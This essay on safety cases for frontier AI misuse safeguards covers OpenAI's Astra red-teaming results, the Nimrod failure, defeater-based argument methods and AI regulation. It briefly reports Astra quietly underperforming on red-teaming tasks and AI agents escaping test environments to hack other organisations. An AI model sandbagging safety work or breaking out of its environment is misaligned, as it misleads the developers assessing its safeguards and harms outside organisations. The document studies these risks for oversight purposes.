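
A reader cannot tell how rare serious jailbreaks are without knowing how many hours the firms worked. OpenAI's own team did find new jailbreaks, so the firms may have had too little time or weaker tools. The firms' results may also reflect fixes OpenAI had already made.

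GPT-5.5, an earlier model, shows why the number of red-teaming hours matters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version. Astra's system card reports AISI's tests of misaligned behaviour and of how easily people can monitor the model, but no AISI test of the misuse safeguards.

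Another possible weakness in such evidence emerged in November. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming. A developer that relied on such a model to attack its safeguards could overestimate how strong they are.

Astra can pursue a goal by itself for hours, so an attacker might need only one jailbreak, provided it lasted for the whole attack. The attack on the public browser took 41 hours in total, and the one on the operating system took up to 12, so the monitors would have that long to detect an attack. A more useful measure than the 91.5% would be how long a jailbroken Astra could work on a real attack before the monitors stopped it.

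### The biology safeguards

Astra's safeguards also have to cover biology, where OpenAI rates it High because of its laboratory knowledge. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra did much better in OpenAI's own test. With no monitors running, it responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological prompts and 97.0% of those with both harmful and legitimate uses. The tests used different questions, and SecureBio may want Astra to refuse requests that OpenAI's policy allows. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it also noted that answers counted as failures varied a lot in how dangerous they were. A reviewer would therefore need to read a sample of the answers to tell whether the missing 17% are dangerous or reflect a disagreement about what Astra should refuse.

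OpenAI argues that a single leak matters little, because a novice would need repeated, tailored help with several stages of the work. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow that process. The argument is reasonable if the leaks are scattered, but much weaker if they cluster around one difficult stage. An attacker could then get all the help available for that stage and find the rest elsewhere. The overall refusal rate could be the same in both cases.

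The stronger safeguards also blocked more harmless requests. Astra refused 4.7% of SecureBio's harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Daybreak Blue and the people inside the fence

OpenAI gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Its Daybreak Blue access has a large effect on the work that Astra will complete:

| Task | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
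|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attacks to test a network's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Defenders write such exploits to find out which flaws to fix first, but criminals can use the same code to break in. The 2.4% shows that the standard safeguards block nearly all of this work when a user asks for it openly. This is useful evidence, but it does not show how often the safeguards would stop someone using a jailbreak.

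For Daybreak Blue users, much of the protection comes from OpenAI's choice of whom to trust. OpenAI verifies identities, requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, and restricts access from high-risk countries. Some requests are still blocked, and on a separate test of more advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

The safety case needs evidence that these checks work. Suppose 5,000 people had Daybreak Blue access and criminals controlled one account in 1,000. Five criminals would then have a model that completes 92% of the exploits they ask for, without a jailbreak. To estimate the real number of criminals with access, a reviewer would need to know how many people have access, how many applicants OpenAI turns down, and how often attackers take over members' accounts. Having a red team apply under false identities would help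 with the second of these.

Keeping the programme small reduces this risk but leaves more defenders without help. OpenAI at first planned to give only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged these limits would prevent some legitimate efforts to fix weaknesses. A company outside Daybreak can ask Astra to help secure its software, but at 2.4% the company will rarely get proof that a suspected flaw is exploitable.

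### What a reader cannot check

There is good public evidence that OpenAI took Astra's abilities seriously and that Astra's safeguards resist jailbreaks better than those of earlier models, but this evidence does not establish that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust than its predecessors", but the predecessors were also less dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardest network, while Astra did so in every completed run. The overall risk could therefore easily be higher even though the safeguards are better.

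OpenAI says only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a reader cannot judge that claim without knowing how much risk OpenAI would accept. If a severe cyberattack would cost $200 billion, a yearly chance of one in 100 would mean $2 billion in expected damage, and a chance of one in 100,000 would mean $2 million. One person might accept the first figure while another insists on the second. OpenAI also does not say whether it compares the risk with a world without Astra or with one in which attackers can use its competitors' models.

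The summary gives no figure for attacker effort either. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist and aims to make them take "considerable time and effort" to find. That could mean six hours, as for GPT-5.5, or six months. Without figures from its red teams, a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI achieved its aim.

There is also no estimate of residual risk. Readers cannot calculate one by multiplying the published percentages, because the percentages come from different tests and the layers may not fail independently. Even a range spanning a factor of 100 would show what the decision depends on, if its assumptions were stated.

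OpenAI also publishes little about its scenarios. It names each of its three cyber catastrophes in one line, but does not describe the steps an attacker would take or where Astra would help most. For biology, it withholds all three detailed scenarios, each of which involves a different pathogen and attacker. Readers therefore cannot check whether the red teams asked for the right kind of help, which was also true of Anthropic's 2025 report.

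OpenAI says it withheld the full internal report because it contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the scenarios, and the company did share its biological scenarios with selected outsiders for feedback. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership used the full report to decide that the safeguards were sufficient, so they may have seen much of what is missing from the summary.

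The same reason does not apply to everything OpenAI left out. Knowing the risk limit or the total hours that the four firms worked would not help anyone attack a power grid. Anthropic published comparable figures on hours for its own red-teaming in 2025. The number of new jailbreaks might encourage a few attackers, but they would not learn from it how to find one. OpenAI could have published all of these and still kept the scenarios, the monitors' thresholds and the jailbreaks themselves secret.

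## Checking whether the argument holds

A reviewer with OpenAI's full Safeguards Report could fill many of the gaps in the public summary, but would still have to judge whether the argument holds. British engineers learned from the loss of a military aircraft how badly that judgement can go wrong.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a pipe hot enough to ignite it. The aircraft's completed safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, but Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

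The people who wrote it believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were only writing down what everyone knew. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists some of the results:

- The safety case said that a fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment where the fire started. No such system existed.
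- It said that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting. In fact, crews used it throughout the flight for extra air conditioning.
- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. In 1988 the fleet had 30 such leaks. If the figure was a rate per aircraft, 30 leaks would take 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night for a year.
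- It left 40% of the hazards open.

A mechanic or crew member could have corrected the first three errors, but Haddon-Cave later recalled that very few people at the Nimrod's base knew the safety case existed. Testing the parts individually might not have prevented the accident either. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft broke. The fuel probably overflowed from a valve that was working as designed, and crews had seen such overflows before.

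An AI developer could repeat the first error by citing a classifier that does not run for customers who reach the model through a partner company, so a reviewer has to compare the safety case with the deployed product. A developer could also make the "safe anyway" argument by pointing out that earlier models caused no catastrophe.

Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short, that the people who operate the equipment help write them, and that the ministry rename them "risk cases" as a reminder that they exist to manage risk. The ministry rejected the new name, according to Feakins and colleagues, but the review still shapes practice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a guide with an appendix on the Nimrod's shortcomings. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

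### Claims, evidence and the reasons that link them

Assurance 2.0, a method by the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby, makes it harder to assume the conclusion. The developer builds the argument for safety, searches for defeaters (reasons which, if true, would invalidate a step in the argument), and then decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried the method on AISI's template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

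They chose the branch about new kinds of attack, for which the template relies on monitoring and a promise to take the model offline, and filled it in with invented details. Part of the result, simplified, looks like this:

```
CLAIM: The developer will detect a new kind of attack and take
the AI offline within 7 days.
|
|  SIDE-CLAIM: the three steps follow one another without delay
|
+-- CLAIM: Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day.
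|      DEFEATER: earlier attacks went unnoticed for weeks
|
+-- CLAIM: Staff revise the safety case within 5 days.
|
+-- CLAIM: Staff take the AI offline within 1 more day.
       EVIDENCE: a successful test of the emergency procedure
       SIDE-CLAIM: the test was realistic
       DEFEATER: managers under pressure to keep the AI online
       may not follow the procedure
```

A side-claim states why the items below a claim are enough to support it. Here, steps of one day, five days and one day take seven days in total only if nobody waits between them.

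An argument can have three kinds of defeater. Suppose a developer cites low test scores as evidence that a model cannot exploit software flaws. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an outsider having gotten the model to exploit a flaw. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as half the test runs having crashed. An undercutting defeater is a reason the scores don't support the claim even if they are accurate, such as the testers having withheld tools that attackers have.

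Until the developer deals with a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The developer can refute the defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument, or accept a minor doubt after assessing how likely and how severe the harm would be. Barrett and colleagues found that this last option barely works for new kinds of attack, because developers can't assess the harm from an attack that nobody has imagined.

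In this method, reviewers also judge how much each piece of evidence adds. One measure is P(C|E) − P(C), which is the reviewer's confidence in claim C after seeing evidence E minus their confidence before seeing it. A test that raises confidence from 90% to 92% adds only 2 points, while one that raises it from 50% to 85% adds 35, even though the final confidence is lower. The Nimrod's reviewers would have scored their documents near zero on this measure, because 30 years of flying had already convinced them that the aircraft was safe.

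### Confidence after ten steps

Suppose that a top-level claim needs ten sub-claims to be true, and that a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

If a reviewer has 5% doubt about each of ten sub-claims but does not know how the sub-claims depend on one another, the doubts add up to at most 50%, so confidence in the whole argument is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% if no two sub-claims can fail together, and 95% if they all fail together or not at all. The model might still be safe when a sub-claim is false, but the safety case would no longer give a reason to think so.

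In the part of the safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined, three links from evidence to claims and four side-claims each need a probability. With made-up values between 60% and 90%, multiplying the seven probabilities gives about 17% confidence in this part. The doubts (100% minus each probability) add up to more than 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. Reaching 95% confidence in this part would require about 99.3% for each item, and reaching 95% in a safety case with 50 items would require about 99.9% for each.

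Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be so sure of items that involve forecasts, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable product. They leave open whether a reliable number for the top-level claim is possible, but think that trying to produce one improves a safety case by showing which doubts matter most. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise trust the numbers more for comparing two versions of an argument than as absolute values. Practitioners are more sceptical. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of such methods and one had a positive view.

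To make the estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, play experts from 40 fields and revise their answers over several rounds. The estimated chance that commercial incentives would discourage a shutdown was 67%, with a standard deviation of 6 points over ten runs. The small spread shows that the procedure gives similar answers each time. It is weak evidence that 67% is right, because 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes.

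Even a rough confidence figure can expose an implausibly low risk estimate. Imagine that a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million per year, and that a reviewer is 95% confident in the argument but thinks the risk would be one in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. The reviewer's overall estimate is then

0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 51 in a million.

Nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. More capability tests would help only if they reduced that 5%.

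Redundancy can raise confidence because only one of several arguments needs to hold. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. Redundancy helps more lower in the tree. Suppose each of the ten sub-claims has two independent lines of evidence, either of which is enough, and each line fails 5% of the time. Both fail only 0.25% of the time, so the chance that all ten sub-claims have support is 0.9975¹⁰, or about 97.5%.

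That figure depends on the two lines of evidence being independent. If a shared mistake invalidates both lines 1% of the time, the doubt about each sub-claim rises to about 1.25%, and confidence in the whole argument falls to 88%. Two capability tests that the same team wrote from the same threat model could easily share a mistake. A capability test and a trial with human participants would share fewer. Barrett and colleagues give the example of monitoring both criminals' chat groups and reports from companies' security teams, since each may reveal attacks that don't appear in the other.

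### A search for defeaters on one claim

Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism. The team that wrote the safety case first imagines that the case has failed and asks why. Then staff who did not work on it look for flaws, and finally outsiders do. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile-defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

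For example, a safeguard argument that relies on a red team's failure to break the safeguards needs the claim that the red team is more capable than the attackers. The developer might support this claim with the red team's contractors' record of breaking other AI systems. A challenger could begin by asking which attackers the claim covers. Almost any professional red team is more capable than a novice, but a novice can copy a jailbreak that an expert has posted online, so the red team has to match the experts even if the threat model concerns novices.

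| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Novices can copy or buy an expert's jailbreak | Records of how quickly the developer finds and repairs jailbreaks that are already circulating |
| The red team is better than the average attacker, but not than the best of 10,000 | Each red-teamer's results, and an estimate of how much faster the best of a larger group would be |
| Red-teamers stop after a few days, while attackers may continue for months | Hours worked by each person, including some who failed after months |
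| The contractors can trick an AI but do not know which biological answers matter | Biologists on the team, and expert grading of the answers |
| The best testers turned the job down because of the pay | A comparison with market rates, or a second test at higher pay |
| Attackers will have better AI tools next year | A new test whenever a much more capable model comes out |
| Outsiders broke an earlier system that this team had failed to break | A contest between the team and outsiders on the same system |

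The last defeater rebuts the claim directly, and the others mostly undercut it. A developer can also test the team's skill by secretly planting weaknesses in a copy of the safeguards. If the team finds 18 of 20, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of such weaknesses it would find is about 72%. The challenger can object that the developer planted only weaknesses it could think of. Jailbreaks that outsiders found in older systems would make a fairer test, provided the team has never seen them.

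If the developer cannot answer a defeater, it has to weaken the claim. For example, it could claim only that the red team is more capable than all but a few specialists, and add that it will repair, within three days, any jailbreak those specialists publish. The commitment to repair jailbreaks is a new claim, so the challenger can look for defeaters to it too.

### A complaint from safety engineers

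A search for defeaters in a finished model's safety case may come too late to change how the developer built the model. Feakins and colleagues make this point as part of a 2026 critique, which argues that AI safety cases have drifted away from safety engineering. AI researchers recommend safety cases partly because safety cases have worked in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this success is no reason to use them for AI if researchers leave out the methods behind it, such as identifying hazards from the start of a project and logging what the developer did about each one.

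Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI researchers construct the arguments. In AISI's cyber template, for instance, evidence sits directly beneath the claim about new kinds of attack, with no argument to connect them. That criticism is correct, and Barrett and colleagues' extra claims and side-claims partly repair the fault. Feakins and colleagues also object to making a separate safety case for each stage, such as initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

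Their own case study includes a branch on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It claims that Feakins and colleagues' imagined developer has sufficiently controlled the model's hazardous output on these subjects, and supports this with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards:

| Control | Evidence in the diagram |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Harmful output falls by X% compared with earlier models |
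| Further training to limit what the model reveals | Training on human feedback reduces dangerous output by X% |
| Written rules for the model, with oversight | Red-teamers need more than X hours to find a jailbreak |
| Monitoring after release | Monitors control harmful output at a rate of X% |
| Checking who users are | Unverified users get limited access, and only identified organisations can retrain the model |

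The branch rightly gives weight to development, since a safety case that began with the finished model could easily leave out the choice of training data. But the case study leaves every result as a placeholder X and does not specify what value would be sufficient. It also defines the hazard as inappropriate or mistaken output, without tracing how a person would use that output to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues' safety case attempts this by estimating the numbers of attackers, attempts and deaths.

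A shorter example in the critique has a similar gap. The developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback and then trains it to reason about safety rules. The person responsible for the risk may then accept a side effect of human feedback, which is that it makes models more inclined to flatter users. But the example includes no estimate of how much dangerous output remains, which is the risk that matters most in a misuse case. The critique is therefore more useful for deciding when to start a safety case than for deciding whether the safeguards are enough.

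### Objections to safety cases in general

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She has long warned of confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

Barrett and colleagues reply that a developer's bias matters less if someone else has the job of finding flaws, much as a prosecutor offsets a defence lawyer. The comparison is fair only if the two sides have similar resources. A developer's team may work on a safety case for months with full access to the model, while an outside reviewer gets only a summary and two weeks to assess it. The developer should therefore give dissenting reviewers a budget, access to the evidence and enough time before release.

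Reviewers can also write a full case that the system is dangerous. This is useful because the author has to describe a complete route to harm, and the developer has to say where that route fails. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggested in 2024 that decision-makers should review such "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that the British ministry rejected risk cases, and that they were originally meant to replace safety cases. But the ministry was considering Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename and reform the safety case, not a proposal to have an opponent write a second document.

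Another objection is that safety cases turn into paperwork. Haddon-Cave found that auditors checked whether an organisation had followed its procedure but seldom asked whether the argument was any good. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply to him that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence of risk throughout development. Reviewers can guard against paperwork by checking a sample of claims themselves. If the developer claims to ban accounts after repeated harmful requests, a reviewer can open an account, send such requests and see whether the account is banned.

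The lack of an accident record is harder to overcome. Aircraft engineers can compare a predicted leak rate with the leaks that mechanics report, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. If ten models have been released without one, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe per release is still about 26%, assuming the releases are independent and equally risky. Even in older industries, it is unclear how much safety cases help. In 2020, Habli and colleagues were still asking in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* which research methods could show whether safety cases work.

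A developer can at least build a track record on the smaller claims by predicting how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will report within three months, how long each repair will take and how many harmful requests the monitors will miss, then publishing the results. A developer whose 90% predictions come true only 60% of the time should lower its confidence in similar claims. Accurate predictions about jailbreaks would still provide little evidence about how many people want to build a weapon.

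Developers also pay many of the experts whose judgement they cite. Outside review is the usual remedy, but it did not prevent the failure of the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems drew up the case with a ministry team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The passages in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* blame both companies for the failure. A law can require outside review, but the reviewers also need the skill to find errors and the freedom to report them. Barrett and colleagues would give more weight to agreement among reviewers with different incentives, so a developer might let a government or a critic of the company choose some of them. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the evaluator also sign a statement explaining why the evidence is sufficient, which doubts the evaluator explored and what evidence could prove the evaluator wrong.

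## Putting the case before regulators and the public

The first readers of a safety case are the people at the company who decide on the release. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All of them answer to the company that wants to sell the model. The law largely determines whether anyone outside the company can read the case, and whether they can act if it is inadequate.

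### Approval and disclosure

Under an approval regime, a developer may not release a product until a regulator accepts its case. If the regulator rejects the case, the developer has to improve the product or the argument, and loses money in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, has recommended such a regime to American lawmakers. Under its proposal, the most advanced models would need an assessment and a licence before release, and the developer would have to prove that the model was suitable.

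Under a disclosure regime, the developer decides whether to release the model and publishes its reasoning or files it with a regulator. The regulator can punish a company that lied or broke its own rules, but usually only once the model is in use and perhaps only after someone has been hurt.

Approval and disclosure regimes differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a trial cannot rule out that a model triples a novice's chance of success. A regulator with approval power can refuse the release for that reason alone. Under a disclosure regime, the company may still release the model if it reports the result honestly.

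### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting describe the Code as voluntary and expect it to concern about 5 to 15 companies. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but can show its compliance in another way.

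Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report has to include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision
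- estimates of the risks, with a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the model with its full abilities drawn out
- the results of all relevant tests, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and human scores where they exist
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards, their limitations, and the measures against theft
- any available reports from independent evaluators, or the reason why none took part

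The first two items amount to a top-level claim, an argument and a scope, and the others supply evidence. A developer who followed the Code carefully would have written most of a safety case. But the Code does not require the developer to set out the argument step by step or to search for defeaters, so a loosely argued essay with good data attached might satisfy it.

The regulator can use the random samples to check a developer's marking, but five samples are too few to catch errors reliably. If the developer had misjudged 10% of the answers in a test, all five samples would look fine about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The regulator would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. It can ask for more samples, and should do so for the tests that matter most to the argument.

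The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A signatory must give it the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, redacted only where national security laws require it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it has sent an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office may therefore not see the test results until three weeks after the public starts using the model, and the company does not need its approval at any point.

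The public gets less information than regulators. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. They must also report serious incidents involving their models to the AI Office, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

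The Code exempts a developer from its security commitment if the developer's model is less capable than some model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But this exemption also has the problem of a moving baseline, because each time a company releases a stronger open-weight model, more of the other developers' models become exempt.

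The Commission's power to act after release moves the EU some way towards a system of approval. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Commission began with requests for information, which asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing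 the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The planned investigations concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. This is misaligned behaviour more than misuse, but the investigations still matter for a misuse case because they raise the question of how far the AI Act's exemption for research extends. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, while legal experts doubted that the Act covers such research. If the experts are right, a developer could keep a highly dangerous model for months before release, with every safeguard turned off for testing, and the AI Office might have little power to ask how well the company was protecting it from theft.

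### The United States and Britain

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is closer to a pure disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when it releases a new model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

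The company therefore writes the rule that it can be fined for breaking, which gives it a reason to write vaguely. A developer that promises to have outside experts test every model can break that promise, so it takes less legal risk by saying only that it "may" consult them. The fine is also small for a large developer. The European maximum is 3% of yearly sales, which would be $600 million for a developer with sales of $20 billion.

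The Californian law is more useful on redactions. A company may withhold details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows a similar model. Anthropic (2026) groups it with the Californian and European rules as a law that requires developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

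Congress has passed no equivalent law. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national requirements and will support state laws "until Congress acts". It has backed four California bills, including one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. The federal government can intervene without a licensing law. In June 2026, its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. But the government acted after the release, and no rule had specified beforehand how robust Anthropic's safeguards had to be.

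Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps, including no requirement for safety evidence before release and no power to halt a deployment. AISI has found jailbreaks that developers missed, but it is not a regulator. It depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it is not guaranteed access to a new model before release, and nothing guarantees action if AISI and the company disagree about whether the model is safe.

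| | What the developer must produce | Who must receive the full version | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Model Report, or equivalent proof of compliance | AI Office, for companies that signed the Code | After release: restriction or recall |
| California | Published framework and transparency report | Nobody, but the company must keep it | None in this law; fines |
| New York (from January 2027) | Published framework | Nobody | None in this law; fines |
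| United States, federal | No general requirement | Nobody | Export controls, used in June 2026 |
| Britain | No general requirement | Nobody; AISI tests models by agreement | None |

None of the five has an approval regime.

### Which company documents are safety cases

A safety case has to argue that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins and colleagues add that the argument should be defensible, which implies that someone gets the chance to challenge it. The developers' documents fall short of this standard in different ways.

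Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest public documents to a safety case. Anthropic introduced them in February 2026 and described its May 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a prototype. A Risk Report explains how a model's abilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together, and assesses the overall level of risk. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, with redactions.

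Anthropic's Risk Reports differ from a safety case in two respects. They cover all of the company's deployed models together, on a schedule, while a safety case covers one system and has to be ready before that system is released. They also do not have to show that the risk is below a fixed limit. Anthropic could conclude that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead anyway, which makes a Risk Report more like the "risk case" that Haddon-Cave wanted after the Nimrod accident. An author who is free to report bad news has less reason to hide it, but readers still need a separate argument that the release is acceptable.

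Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report in certain circumstances. The reviewers must know AI safety research well, be free of major conflicts of interest, and see the report with few or no redactions. They then publish a review of Anthropic's reasoning and decisions. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required such a review, although it was running pilots. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) reports that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has had the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. This is better than letting managers choose their own reviewers, though reviewers chosen by a government would be more independent.

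OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out how the company treats all its models, so it is not itself a safety case, but it commits the company to writing something close to one for each model it covers. OpenAI promises to document why the model's risks are acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification might fail, both of which the European Code requires. When OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May, the company explained that its Preparedness Framework remained the basis for its own decisions. The public cannot judge the quality of the promised justifications from the Frontier Governance Framework alone. Outside scrutiny is also optional, since OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from independent experts.

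In September 2026, OpenAI went further and said in guidelines that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called "an aspirational north star". The guidelines cover the dangers of training, not what the public might do with the finished model. By November, safety cases had become part of the company's process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These safety cases may meet the definition, but outsiders can't tell without seeing one.

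Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind conducts a safety case review before it launches a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds. The review has to show that safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level. The company both writes and judges the case, so the commitment depends on its internal reviewers' willingness to reject an inadequate case.

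### Details that help critics and attackers

Publishing the details of a misuse safety case can help attackers. A lift's safety case does not carry this risk, because no reader can use a report of how the brake was tested to make the lift fall. Suppose a developer writes that its red team concentrated on four stages of making a weapon, because novices fail at those stages and the model could help most there. A biologist might notice that the list leaves out a fifth stage, which the safeguards do not cover, but an attacker could use the same list as a plan of study.

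Developers and regulators have tried several ways around this.

A redacted public version of a safety case reaches the most readers. Outsiders can use it to check the arithmetic, spot steps that do not follow and compare developers, but they cannot tell whether testers asked the model for the right kind of help, which is often the weakest part of a misuse case.

Developers can give **full versions to governments**, which may know more than the developers do, since intelligence agencies have information about who is trying to build weapons. The European Code follows this approach. The approach requires officials who can find errors, and it creates a new target, because an office with every developer's full report has a list of every developer's weak points.

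Vetted reviewers can add expertise that a government lacks, but it matters who writes the conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind paid outside testers and let them choose their own methods. Google DeepMind's own experts then rated how severe the findings were and wrote the reports. This arrangement produces independent evidence, but the developer still judges it. Reviewers who only read documents may also fail to notice that a safeguard exists only on paper, as the Nimrod's fire suppression system did. Researchers at GovAI have proposed embedded assessments to examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices (listed beside GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*).

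**Summaries of what was withheld** take little effort to write and can be used with the other three. California's requirement to describe each type of redaction is a start. A more useful summary would also state which claim the hidden evidence supports, who outside the company has read it, and whether those readers found it sufficient. Instead of "We removed two pages for safety reasons", which readers can't assess, a developer could write "We removed the list of 40 test questions that supports our claim about novices; three outside virologists read it, and one thought that it left out an important stage". Readers would then know what the virologist doubted without learning which stage was missing.

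A developer can sort the contents of a case by how much each part would help an attacker:

| Part of the case | Use to an attacker | What the public could see | What governments and vetted reviewers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit and baseline | None | Everything | Everything |
| Red-team hours, team size and pay | Very little | Everything | Everything, with each person's results |
| Rates of wrongly refused requests | Very little | Everything, by profession | Everything, with examples |
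| Number of jailbreaks found | Some | A figure, after repair | Each jailbreak and its repair |
| Test questions on weapons | High | How many, who wrote them, reviewers' opinions | The questions and graded answers |
| Routes to a weapon and where novices fail | High | Whether reviewers think a route is missing | The full threat model |

How much a developer can publish also depends on the threat. Details of a software flaw lose most of their value to an attacker once users have installed the fix, so a developer can publish a fuller cyber case after a few months. A method of making a pathogen more dangerous stays useful to an attacker indefinitely, so the redactions in a biological case may have to be permanent, which makes the vetted reviewers more important.

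Secrecy also creates a risk that a developer will quietly improve its argument after an accident. To prevent this, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the full document on the day it releases the model. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one word of the file produces a different string. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but an investigator who obtained the document years later could use it to confirm that this was the version the developer had relied on.

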